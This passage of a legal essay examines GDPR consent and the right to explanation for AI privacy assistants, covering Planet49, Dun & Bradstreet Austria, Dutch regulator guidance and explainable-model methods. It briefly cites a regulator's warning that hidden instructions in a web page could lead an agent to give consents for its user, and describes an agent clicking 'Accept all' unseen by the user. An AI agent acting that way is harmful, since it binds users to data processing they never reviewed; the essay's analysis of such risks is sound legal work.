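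In that case the service provider had ticked the box, but a tick by the user's own assistant raises the same problem. A box that she leaves untouched is just as hard to interpret, and Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out pre-ticked boxes regardless of who ticked them. A supplier would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that its assistant is different because the user chose it and the tick reflects her past choices. The safer design is to mark "Accept" as recommended and leave the box empty.

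In *Planet49*, the Court also required that users be able to determine easily the consequences of any consent they might give. For the lottery's cookies, this included how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them. Neither fact appears explicitly on the Board's list, which is only a minimum.

Article 7(3) also lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If an assistant lets users agree with one tap, it should keep a list of what they accepted and let them withdraw just as quickly. The effects of withdrawal can show that the original consent was invalid. In one of the Board's examples, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only to a limited extent after the user withdraws consent. The Board concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must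 delete the data. A supplier that notices this pattern has good reason to change its advice about the app.

### Whether the reason for the advice counts

It is less clear whether the woman must also know why the assistant recommended "Accept" before her consent is informed.

The text of the GDPR suggests that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't know the assistant's reasons for recommending it. Article 4(11) defines consent as agreement to the processing of personal data, and all six items on the Board's list concern that processing. Requiring the reasons would also be impractical, because the weather company cannot explain software that it does not control and may not know about. If its legal basis depended on those reasons, it could never tell whether it had valid consent. People also consent on the advice of friends and newspapers, and nobody thinks the consent is invalid if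 the friend gave no reasons.

On the other hand, the information is meant to help people make informed decisions, and the Board accepts that they may sometimes need more than the minimum to genuinely understand the processing. A user who skips the notice because she trusts her assistant has, in effect, based her agreement on the recommendation. In the storm-alert case, the model put the chance that she would refuse at 45%, but she might take "Accept" to mean that someone had checked the request and found it safe. She would probably think harder if she knew the figure. The comparison with a friend is also imperfect, because she can ask a friend what the advice is based on.

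The narrower reading still seems legally right. Her mistake is about the adviser, not the processing, and a company that has explained its request properly should not lose its legal basis because of it. The answer changes if the company supplies or pays for the recommendation, because it then knows the reason for it, and hiding that reason could mean that the consent is not freely given. The answer may also change if the assistant replaces the company's notice with its own summary. The assistant's reason for its recommendation might then be all she sees, and if it omits who gets the data and why, she is not informed about the request.

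### Whether software can consent for its user

Kortesniemi and Kremer compare four ways of giving consent and consider all but the fourth feasible under the GDPR. In the first, people work through the choices alone. In the second, they copy recommendations from a source they trust. In the third, the recommender preloads its suggestions into the consent form as a slider with a few positions, each allowing more processing than the last, and the user picks a position and presses a button. In the fourth, an assistant adjusts every consent automatically as the user starts or stops using services.

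Five years later, Morel and Fischer-Hübner similarly argued that consent without any interaction from the user is neither informed nor freely given. They also rejected a compromise proposed by Colnago and colleagues, in which the assistant agrees but holds the data "in escrow" while the user has time to review and object. This would treat the user's silence as consent, which is an opt-out, whereas the GDPR requires an opt-in.

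Someone who authorises software in January to consent for them cannot know what a company will ask for in June. This is the problem with delegating consent, though there are reasonable arguments for allowing it. People authorise others to sign contracts for them, and switching on an assistant is itself an affirmative act. The GDPR also lets parents consent for young children, although a parent can read a request before agreeing to it.

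How serious this is depends on the arrangement. Suppose the assistant shows the woman fifty suggestions and a button marked "Apply all". If they are all refusals, one tap is fine. If they are acceptances, the tap is active behaviour, but it cannot provide the separate opt-ins that the Board requires for different purposes. One tap might be enough if fifty named companies wanted the same data for the same purpose, because the Board allows a single consent to cover several named partners of a retailer on those terms. Extending that to fifty unrelated companies would be risky.

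The slider has a similar weakness, because a user can accept several purposes with one movement. Kortesniemi and Kremer think it may qualify as a technical setting, a way to consent under Recital 32, if it represents the processing adequately and the user can open the details. That is doubtful because the Board insists on separate opt-ins.

The woman might also give her assistant a standing instruction to allow the use of her precise location for storm alerts but never for advertising. In *Guidelines 05/2020*, the Board accepts in principle that people can consent through browser settings, but the consent must be granular for each purpose and the information should name the controllers. She can state a purpose in advance, but she cannot name companies she has not yet come across. Her instruction could work for a list of companies she has approved. For any other company, the assistant can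 use the instruction to make a recommendation and let her confirm it.

Kortesniemi and Kremer are also sceptical of general consents given in the past. They think a template may be acceptable if the user can review her choices when the consent is given. They argue that Article 22 applies when software consents automatically by predicting her wishes from a profile instead of following her rule, so the duty to explain applies again.

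Consent is hardest to defend when a personal agent gives it while doing another task. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a dry weekend for a hike. The agent opens a weather site, meets a cookie banner and clicks "Accept all" because that is the quickest way to the forecast. The user never sees the page. The lottery entrants in *Planet49* had at least been on the page with the text about cookies, and the Court still refused to infer their consent from a button they pressed for another reason.

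Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent could, by mistake or because of an attack, give consents or enter into contracts for its user in exchange for access to a service such as news. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a web page that the agent then follows. The authority accepts that new relationships between users and companies can be legitimate, as long as the user is not mistaken about whom she is dealing with and the agent is not allowed to consent automatically "without some kind of control".

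That last phrase could mean that the user confirms every consent, or only that she sets limits beforehand. AEPD suggests measures of both kinds, such as letting people define lists of permitted and forbidden processing and requiring an express action from the user before an agent sends data to third parties. The guidance is for organisations that use agents, not for domestic use, so it does not directly govern the woman's hiking trip.

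An agent's click may look exactly like a person's to the website. Article 7(1) requires the controller to demonstrate that the data subject consented, and a logged click becomes weaker evidence of consent as more clicks come from software. The website could fairly reply that it had no way to tell the difference. The GDPR has no specific rule for cases where a user's own agent misleads a controller, so for now it is prudent to design agents that refuse consent or stop to ask the user. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a browser tool, Consent-O-Matic, that leaves a cookie notice on the screen when it cannot handle the notice automatically. They recommend transparency even for automated refusals, because predictions can be wrong and users need to be able to correct the errors.

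### Machine-readable consent signals

A standing instruction would be far more useful if websites had to obey it. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal included Article 88b for this purpose. People would set their choices once, for example in a browser, and the software would send them to websites in machine-readable form.

In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, Dachwitz (2026) called the proposed article the only part of the package also meant to make users' lives easier, and wrote that it could rid the European internet of cookie banners. After intensive lobbying, the member states turned against it. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google* that they removed it on 18 June 2026.

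The negotiating position that the Council of the EU agreed in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) puts no obligation on browsers, Cornelißen reports. According to Rijo, it would instead make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Parliament could still bring the signals back, but its camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). As of December 2026, Article 88b is not law.

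The nineteen groups in Rijo's report want the article restored, with signals that bind each controller separately for each purpose. A signal tied to a named company and purpose could meet the Board's conditions for consent through settings, but a general "yes" broadcast by a browser would not. Even the specific signal would carry only the user's answer, so somebody would still have to explain the request before she set it to "yes". A user can send a general "no" without that explanation. A general "no" would also be more useful under the four-month rule than it is today, because one automated refusal would spare the user several repeat requests.

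### Solove's objection

All of this assumes that people can protect themselves if they know enough. The American law professor Daniel Solove disputed that in *Privacy self-management and the consent dilemma* (2013). He argued that people deal with too many companies to manage their privacy one decision at a time, and that they cannot foresee what those companies will learn by combining pieces of data that each look harmless. Better notices do not solve this, because the harm may come years later from a combination that nobody had planned when the person agreed.

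Kortesniemi and Kremer, who draw on Solove, sort the obstacles to meaningful consent by how hard they are to overcome. Better law and tools can deal with the number of decisions, take-it-or-leave-it terms, and the delay between consent and harm. They cite an estimate by McDonald and Cranor that an average person would need 80 to 300 hours a year just to read the privacy policies of the websites she visits. Tools can only partly solve the problems of aggregation, later uses by third parties, and limited human attention. No system in which each person decides for herself can solve the problems of social pressure to share and data that reveal something about other people.

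The best reply to Solove is that, with an assistant, the woman no longer has to assess every company. She has to know her own wishes and judge whether one assistant deserves her trust, which is more manageable. The assistant can also gather information that no notice contains, such as a company's record of selling data.

The reply is much more convincing for refusals than for acceptances, though. It works best when people delegate decisions to software, and the consent rules restrict letting software consent on their behalf. If an assistant lawfully turns down fifty requests a week and brings its user the three she might want to accept, she has enough time to understand those three.

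An explanation does little about aggregation, because the assistant cannot foresee every later combination of data either. Here the GDPR relies on limits that consent does not lift. The Board stresses that a controller with valid consent must still observe the principles of fairness and necessity, and that consent does not legitimise collecting more data than the stated purpose requires. An explanation also cannot help with other people's data. If an app requests the woman's address book, she may fully understand the request and the advice, but the friends listed in it will have had no say.

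## What the explanation must contain

If Article 22 covers what an assistant does, its supplier owes the user "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define that phrase. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether it entitles a person to know why a system reached a particular result about her, or only how the system works in general.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

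After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, researchers, government bodies and journalists claimed that it created a right to have automated decisions explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works and explaining a specific decision. The supplier of the weather-app assistant would explain the system by telling all its users that the assistant considers their earlier answers, and would explain a decision by telling one woman that her earlier refusals had pushed her result towards "deny". Wachter and colleagues accepted a limited right to an explanation of the system, which they called a "right to be informed", but found no legal basis for a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

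Wachter and colleagues base much of their case on where the word "explanation" appears. Under Recital 71, a person should be able to obtain an explanation of a solely automated decision about her. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards a controller must provide, including human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation. An earlier draft of the regulation had included one, and they concluded that the legislators left it out on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 concern notices that a controller normally gives before making a decision, when there is no individual result to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues read it the same way.

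Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the phrase in Articles 13 to 15 was enough. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable her to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations can be separated. For example, anyone who has the weather assistant's starting value, its four weights and the formula can calculate the woman's 0.73 from the facts of her case.

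Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the drafting history, and few general notices are nearly as complete as that set of numbers. But under their reading, people had a right to contest decisions but could not learn the reasons for them. The CJEU settled the question eight years later in a dispute over a phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

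CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, the court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. It concluded that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not properly justified its refusal to say more.

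CK had won a final judgment, but it did not get her any more information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing further. She went to court again. The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

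- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The intervals matter because a scoring system often treats a range of people alike. An agency might give everyone between 30 and 39 the same points for age. In the weather-app example, the equivalent would be how many days a week the woman must open the app before the assistant counts her as a daily user.

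The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the agency would have to supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The agency had sent CK information, including a score, that showed her to have very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. It asked the CJEU what "meaningful" requires and whether CK must be able to verify what she receives, because otherwise a controller could send people incorrect explanations.

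### What the CJEU required

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the official language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish use words that convey importance. The English and German words can suggest both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. It also read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles".

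The Court then held that Article 12's requirement to communicate concisely and intelligibly applies to everything a person can obtain under Article 15, including information about automated decisions.

The Court settled the older dispute mainly by looking to the purpose of the right. According to the Court, the main reason to give a person this information is to let her express her view on the decision and contest it, and she cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The Court drew on Recital 71 but located the right in the article itself, so Wachter and colleagues' reading of that article as covering only the system's general functioning is no longer tenable for solely automated decisions.

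The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. So the agency could not satisfy this duty by describing an equal weighting of CK's data if the assessment that lost her the contract had worked differently. The Court held that if the Vienna court found that the actual result differed from the one the agency had given her, the agency would have to explain why.

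The Court also held that a controller cannot comply by just sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the weather assistant's supplier sent the woman its logistic function and five numbers, the answer would be accurate and complete, but most users could not use it. The explanation must at least let her understand which of her personal data the system used. A controller must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

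For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court suggested a simpler explanation. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An agency giving this kind of counterfactual explanation might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The Court said only that a national court "could" find this sufficient. It did not say that a counterfactual is always required or always enough.

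The CJEU was less helpful about verification. CK can use the ordinary right of access to check that the agency has her correct date of birth and to get the credit profile that it sent to the operator. But the Court did not address every item on the expert's list, and it gave her no general right to test the explanation herself. Although she is entitled to a true account of how the agency assessed her, without the formula and other people's scores she may need an authority or a court to establish that it is true.

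### Trade secrets and other people's data

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it that way. A scoring formula can easily meet this test. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party.

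In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The right to data protection is not absolute. Under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets or the rights of others, but the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it cannot weigh the competing interests alone. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much, if any, the person may see. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so submitting a formula to them does not make it public.

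This procedure can also be used for the expert's list of comparison scores, which consisted of other people's data. The Vienna court had asked whether a judge or an authority could inspect those data to check the agency's account without showing the data to CK. The CJEU accepted that the material should go to the authority or court, which would decide case by case what CK could receive.

It is less clear when the controller must submit the information. Read literally, the judgment seems to require this whenever a controller withholds something on these grounds. An authority would receive a lot of paperwork if every supplier of a scoring system did this for every request. A more practical reading is that the duty arises once the person has complained or sued, but the Court did not say so.

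If the supplier regards the assistant's weights as a trade secret, it can probably omit the exact figure of +1.2 for advertising from its first answer, because the woman can understand the result without it. It would have a much weaker case for concealing that the advertising purpose counted at all. Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold the data she supplied herself.

When an assistant bases its advice on what similar users chose, explaining that advice can reveal other people's data. The supplier can usually tell a user that most users with similar answers refused, without identifying any of them. But if the comparison group is the three other people on her family plan, saying this would disclose something about her relatives, and the supplier would have to describe the group more vaguely or take the matter to the data-protection authority.

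### The Dutch draft guidance

The judgment describes what an explanation must achieve but leaves most of its contents open. The most detailed attempt to specify them is draft guidance from the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), dated 21 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). Public consultation on the draft opened the same day and closed on 26 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation*, 2026).

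The AP also held a workshop on the draft in May at CPDP, a data-protection conference. CPDP's announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, promised guidance "later this year". The AP had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would be one national authority's interpretation, which courts and other authorities need not follow.

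The draft separates general explanations from specific ones, as Wachter and colleagues did, but treats both as mandatory for decisions under Article 22. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, an organisation should always provide the general explanation without being asked, usually before it makes any decision. This explanation describes the process, all the categories of personal data the system may use, and the overall weight of the factors.

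The specific explanation concerns one person's result, and the organisation provides it on request. It has three parts:

- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weights in this case, the steps it took, and intermediate results like scores or categories
- the relationship between the data and the decision

For the AP, "logic" refers mainly to that relationship, and less to the mathematics. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes an example from the draft. A man in Finland asked why a lender had automatically rejected his loan application. He discovered that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A list of the data used would have included his sex and language, but it would not have shown that either had led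 to the rejection.

The draft's demand for weights and intermediate steps is compatible with *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the CJEU said that a detailed description of every step is not an adequate explanation. The AP asks only for the essential elements. Its example of a weighting is a plain statement that the loan amount and the applicant's income played an important role, which a controller can give without disclosing a coefficient.

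The CJEU and the AP differ more substantially on counterfactuals. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough in a case like CK's, while the AP warns that organisations may need to add other information. A supplier outside the Netherlands could reasonably rely on the judgment and give a counterfactual without any weights, but this would be risky because the Court left the question to the national judge.

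The division between general and specific explanations also depends on the model. The weather assistant's logistic regression uses the same weights for every user, so once the supplier has published them, the specific explanation only has to add which factors were present and what they added up to. In many other models, the same factor can count heavily for one person and hardly at all for another, so the general explanation reveals much less about any single result.

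Some models may be impossible to explain well enough. PPC Land reports that, according to the draft, no current technique sufficiently explains the most opaque models, and that an organisation must establish whether it can meet its duties before it deploys one. This strict requirement follows from the CJEU's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse. It could affect a supplier that wants a large neural network to refuse permissions automatically, at least where a refusal is significant enough to fall under Article 22.

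The deadline for explanations suits loans better than phone permissions. An organisation normally has one month to answer a request for a specific explanation, and up to two more if the request is complex. The woman answers a permission request in a few seconds. A later explanation might persuade her to change the setting, but it arrives too late to inform her original answer. To inform that answer, the supplier has to show its reasons next to the advice.

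The draft follows the CJEU on secrecy and adds some practical requirements. An organisation that limits an explanation must identify a concrete interest, not just a general concern about its business. It must explain as much as it can, for example what the algorithm does, even if it cannot disclose the algorithm itself. It must also tell the person that the explanation is limited and why, and that she can complain to the AP or go to court.

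The AP accepts a second ground for limiting an explanation: the risk that people will use it to game the system. A user has little reason to game advice about her own phone, but an app developer does have a reason. If developers learned that the assistant adds 1.2 points for advertising, which they could do by installing it and reading its explanations, some might describe their purpose as "improving our services" instead. This risk mostly justifies keeping exact weights and thresholds confidential. The supplier would gain very little by hiding from users that advertising counts against a request, because any developer could guess it.

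### The weather-app explanation, element by element

The table restates these requirements as sentences the woman could read. They are written for a case in which the assistant's supplier processes her data on its own server, which makes the supplier a controller. The last column shows which elements the supplier must provide only if Article 22 applies, on the narrow reading of the words "at least in those cases".

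| Element | What the user would read | Only if Article 22 applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the processing | "We use your earlier answers and your app use to predict which requests you would want to refuse." | No, this belongs in the ordinary privacy notice |
| Existence of an automated decision | "Software produces this result. Nobody on our staff checks it first." | Yes |
| General logic | "For every request we look at its purpose, how precise the data are, how you answered similar requests and how often you use the app." | Yes |
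| Her data used in this case | "We used two facts about you: you have refused similar requests, and you use this app every day." | Partly. She can obtain the data anyway, but not a statement of how this result used them |
| Weights in this case | "The advertising purpose counted most towards refusal, then your earlier refusals, then the precise location. Your daily use counted against refusal." | Yes |
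| Intermediate result | "We estimated a 73% chance that you would choose to refuse. We recommend refusal above 50%." | Partly. The 73% is personal data about her, but the threshold is not |
| Link from data to result | "Without the advertising purpose, we would not have recommended refusal. Changing the facts about you would have made no difference." | Yes |
| Significance and consequences | "If you refuse, the app cannot show a forecast for where you are until you type in a place." | Yes |
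| Rights | "If we refuse a request automatically, you can ask a member of staff to review it, give your view and contest it." | Yes |
| Limits on the explanation | "We do not publish exact weights, because developers could use them to disguise advertising. You can complain to the data-protection authority." | Yes, if the supplier withholds something |

A suggestion that the woman confirms probably falls outside Article 22. The supplier would then have to state the purpose in its notice and, if she asked for access, give her the data and the 73%. It could withhold the rest, subject to its general duty of fairness. If the assistant refused requests automatically and a refusal had serious effects, as with the glucose monitor, the supplier would have to provide everything in the table. The requirement to provide the weights and intermediate results comes from the Dutch draft, so its legal basis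 is less certain than that of the requirements in the GDPR's text or the judgment.

The user can access the 73% because, according to PPC Land, the AP treats scores that an algorithm derives about a person as that person's personal data. The CJEU took a similar view of CK's credit profile. The supplier must also present the number intelligibly, so it should at least tell the user that the 73% is a prediction of what she herself would choose.

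The sentence about how the data led to the result must be justified with arithmetic. Removing the advertising purpose lowers her score from 1.0 to −0.2, as in the storm-alert request, and the assistant recommends refusal only when the score is above zero. The table below shows the same request with only the two facts about her changed.

| Has she refused similar requests? | Does she use the app daily? | Score | Advice |
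|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 1.4 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | Refuse |
| No | No | 0.5 | Refuse |

So the assistant would have given every user the same advice about this request. That is worth telling someone who thinks she is getting personal advice, but the sentence about weights does not convey it. Her earlier refusals did contribute the second-largest number of points, so a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that they affected the outcome.

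A counterfactual can also mislead. The CJEU referred to variations in the personal data that the system takes into account. A supplier that followed this wording strictly would tell the woman only that no change in her own data would have altered the result. It would omit the advertising purpose, because that is a fact about the request. She needs both halves of the sentence in the table, which is a good reason to prefer the AP's position that one technique may have to supplement another, even if a court might accept less.

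### Whether the right achieves much

The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš counts the right to an explanation among the most important remedies people have for contesting AI, because understanding how a system works is arguably the first step towards holding anyone to account for it. The title of Metikoš's article on the right, *A Procedural Sedative*, expresses a common worry that procedural rights calm people without solving the problem.

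CK's case strongly supports the doubt. She won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still explaining to the Vienna court what she was entitled to receive. Article 15(1)(h) does not oblige the phone operator to give her a contract once she has the explanation. She can contest the refusal and have it reconsidered, but the result may be the same. The controller also writes the explanation and chooses what to emphasise, and she has limited means of checking it.

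The right also depends on people using it, and many don't know what they can ask for. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they have a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

The main reply is that procedural rights produce evidence, which can lead to changes that the rights themselves do not require. The Finnish applicant's request revealed that a lender's system took account of sex and language, and started a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. Drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola have also used the right. In the case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted a group of drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms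 worked.

Regulators have also started to impose large penalties. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) summarises a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said drivers "were deactivated without warning". Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine.

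Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) presents a smaller case, in which Hamburg's regulator imposed a fine, as a practical consequence of both the SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet* judgments.

The Uber fine is better evidence that regulators enforce Article 22 than that individual explanations work. The AP fined Uber for making unlawful decisions and for giving drivers too little information in advance, and the drivers needed a regulator with investigative powers to get this result. They had also lost income, so the effect on them was plainly significant. Someone who has missed an automatic weather forecast is unlikely to complain, and an authority with limited staff is unlikely to prioritize her complaint if she does. For most privacy assistants, the threat of a fine therefore adds little force to the duty to explain.

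The criticism also matters less for advice, because the woman can ignore a recommendation without contesting it. An explanation is useful to her before she taps, when she has to judge whether the assistant's reasons are good ones for her. The CJEU designed its test for people who want to challenge a decision someone else has made, so a supplier could satisfy it without telling her whether the weather company sells location data.

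## How explanations of privacy recommendations are produced

A supplier that decides to explain its advice needs software that turns a calculation into something a person can read. With a transparent model, the explanation can show the steps that led to the result. An opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to work out which inputs mattered. The newest assistants use language models, which can write a reason along with the advice.

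### Four privacy types and a decision tree

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Default Privacy Setting Prediction*, Löbner, Tesfay and colleagues (2021) designed a transparent assistant that asks a new user at most five questions and predicts their answers to 75 or more others. The predictions come from a survey of 10,000 people in Japan, who rated their willingness to share 16 types of data for each of five purposes (80 combinations) on a scale from 1 to 6.

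The k-means algorithm sorted the respondents into groups. It treats each person's 80 answers as a point in space, starts with a few provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

The researchers chose four groups and matched them to an established classification of privacy attitudes, which runs from "fundamentalist" through "pragmatist" to "unconcerned". The average answer was 1.2 in the most private group and 4.8 in the least private. Three groups would have given slightly better predictions, but the researchers used four to make the model explainable, since none of the three would have fitted the "unconcerned" type.

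The assistant places a new user in one of the groups with a decision tree. To build the tree, an algorithm looks for the question that most reduces the uncertainty about which group a person belongs to. It measures that uncertainty as entropy, where p₁ to p₄ are the shares of people in the four groups:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Entropy is 0 bits if everyone is in the same group and 2 bits if the four groups are equally large. In the survey it was 1.63 bits. A question's information gain is the average drop in entropy once someone has answered it. The algorithm puts the question with the largest gain at the top of the tree, then repeats the search separately for the people who gave each answer.

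In this tree, every user first answers a question about sharing session information, such as cookies, for behaviour analysis, and then up to four more questions that depend on her earlier answers. Anyone who answers 6 to the first question goes straight into the least private group. Löbner and colleagues concede that a single mistaken answer could then misclassify a user, and that people might mistrust a result that comes so quickly.

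Once the assistant has placed the user in a group, it rounds the 80 averages that make up the group's centre to whole numbers and uses them to fill in the answers she has not given. The researchers calculated how accurate this would be, but their prototype did not yet fill in individual settings.

The explanation is a picture of the user's path through the tree. It shows each question she answered, the probability of each group at that point, and where the other possible answers would have led. In one example, the user's first two answers point to the most private group, the third leaves the result close to chance, and only the last settles it. In another branch, changing an answer from 3 to 6 makes no difference. A user can see from this picture how firm her classification is.

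But the picture only explains how the user was placed in her group. The assistant recommends a particular setting because it was the average answer in her group, and everyone else in the group gets the same prediction. An explanation of the setting would have to include this.

### What transparency cost

Nakamura and colleagues had already used the same survey to build two opaque models with support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing boundaries through a space with many dimensions. Those models were 85% and 82% accurate, compared with 83.33% for the transparent model.

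All three figures use a simplified scale that merges the six possible answers into three. On the full scale, the transparent model predicted 68.87% of answers correctly, and only 51.66% for users it placed in the smallest group. That group had just 38 members in the test data. Löbner and colleagues had added synthetic members to the training data so that the algorithm would give the group enough weight, but the finished tree still assigned too many users from other groups to it.

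Löbner and colleagues compare the 68.87% with random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. This test is too easy because most respondents were reluctant to share anything. About 40% of all answers were a 1 and another 30% were a 2, so a program that always predicted the lowest of the three merged levels would be right about 70% of the time without asking any questions. The transparent model still compares well with the opaque ones, but all three improve on that simple guess by less than their headline figures suggest.

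The researchers' final tree has 159 nodes, counting both questions and end points, which is too many to display legibly. They tried pruning it to 33 nodes by removing every end point that fewer than 50 people reached. The F1 score, which combines the share of each group's members that the tree finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct, fell from 79.9 to 77.62. They rejected the smaller tree because they thought the clearer explanation did not justify the lower score.

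That choice is debatable, because a patient reader could check all 33 nodes of the smaller tree, whereas a user of the larger one sees only a summary of her own path. Löbner and colleagues see some advantage in hiding the rest of the tree, because doing so makes it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the survey data from the model.

Löbner and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, although an earlier experiment had given them good reason to. In 2018 Nakamura and colleagues showed 552 people predictions of their privacy choices. The predictions were either real, skewed towards privacy, skewed towards sharing, or random. Skewing them in either direction made no statistically significant difference to how many predictions people accepted. Löbner and colleagues concluded that a malicious supplier could easily push users towards sharing, and that such a system needs explanations.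 It is unknown whether their picture of the tree would help anyone notice a skewed prediction.

### Feature attribution

A random forest combines the results of hundreds of decision trees, too many for a person to follow. Feature attribution explains such a model by giving each input a number that shows how much it raised or lowered the result.

Two methods are especially common. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's result for each and fits a simple model to those results. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. For a privacy recommendation, the factors are the team and the score is what they have to divide. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

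φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that does not include *i*. |S| is the number of factors in *S*, and v(S) is the average score expected when one knows only those factors. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when one also learns factor *i*. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the factors in *S* come before *i* when one learns the factors one at a time in a random order.

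The weather-app example has four factors, which can be learned in 24 orders. Suppose that each factor is present in half of all requests, independently of the others. Before any factor is known, the expected score is the starting value of −1.5 plus half of all the points, or −0.25. Learning that the purpose is advertising raises the expected points for that factor from 0.6 to 1.2, so its contribution is 0.6. This contribution is the same in every order because the model adds up the points.

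| Factor | Points when present | Average points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is advertising | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| The location is precise | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| She has refused similar requests | +0.9 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| She uses the app daily | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 1.25. Adding the average of −0.25 gives the woman's score of 1.0. Shapley values always account for the whole difference between the average result and the actual one, which is a large part of their appeal.

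The order in which someone learns the factors matters when they interact. A different model might give one point only if the purpose is advertising and the location is precise. The average score is 0.25. Someone who learns about the advertising first raises her expectation to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If she already knows that the location is precise, learning about the advertising raises it from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The Shapley value for advertising is the average of those gains, 0.375, and the precise location gets the same.

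The result also depends on what counts as an average request. If 90% of requests were for advertising, the woman's average score would be 0.23 and the contribution of advertising would fall from 0.6 to 0.12. Her earlier refusals would then rank first, although neither the model nor her case had changed. A supplier that tells users which factor "counted most" has therefore chosen a comparison, and users will not know about that choice unless the supplier tells them.

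### Counterfactuals

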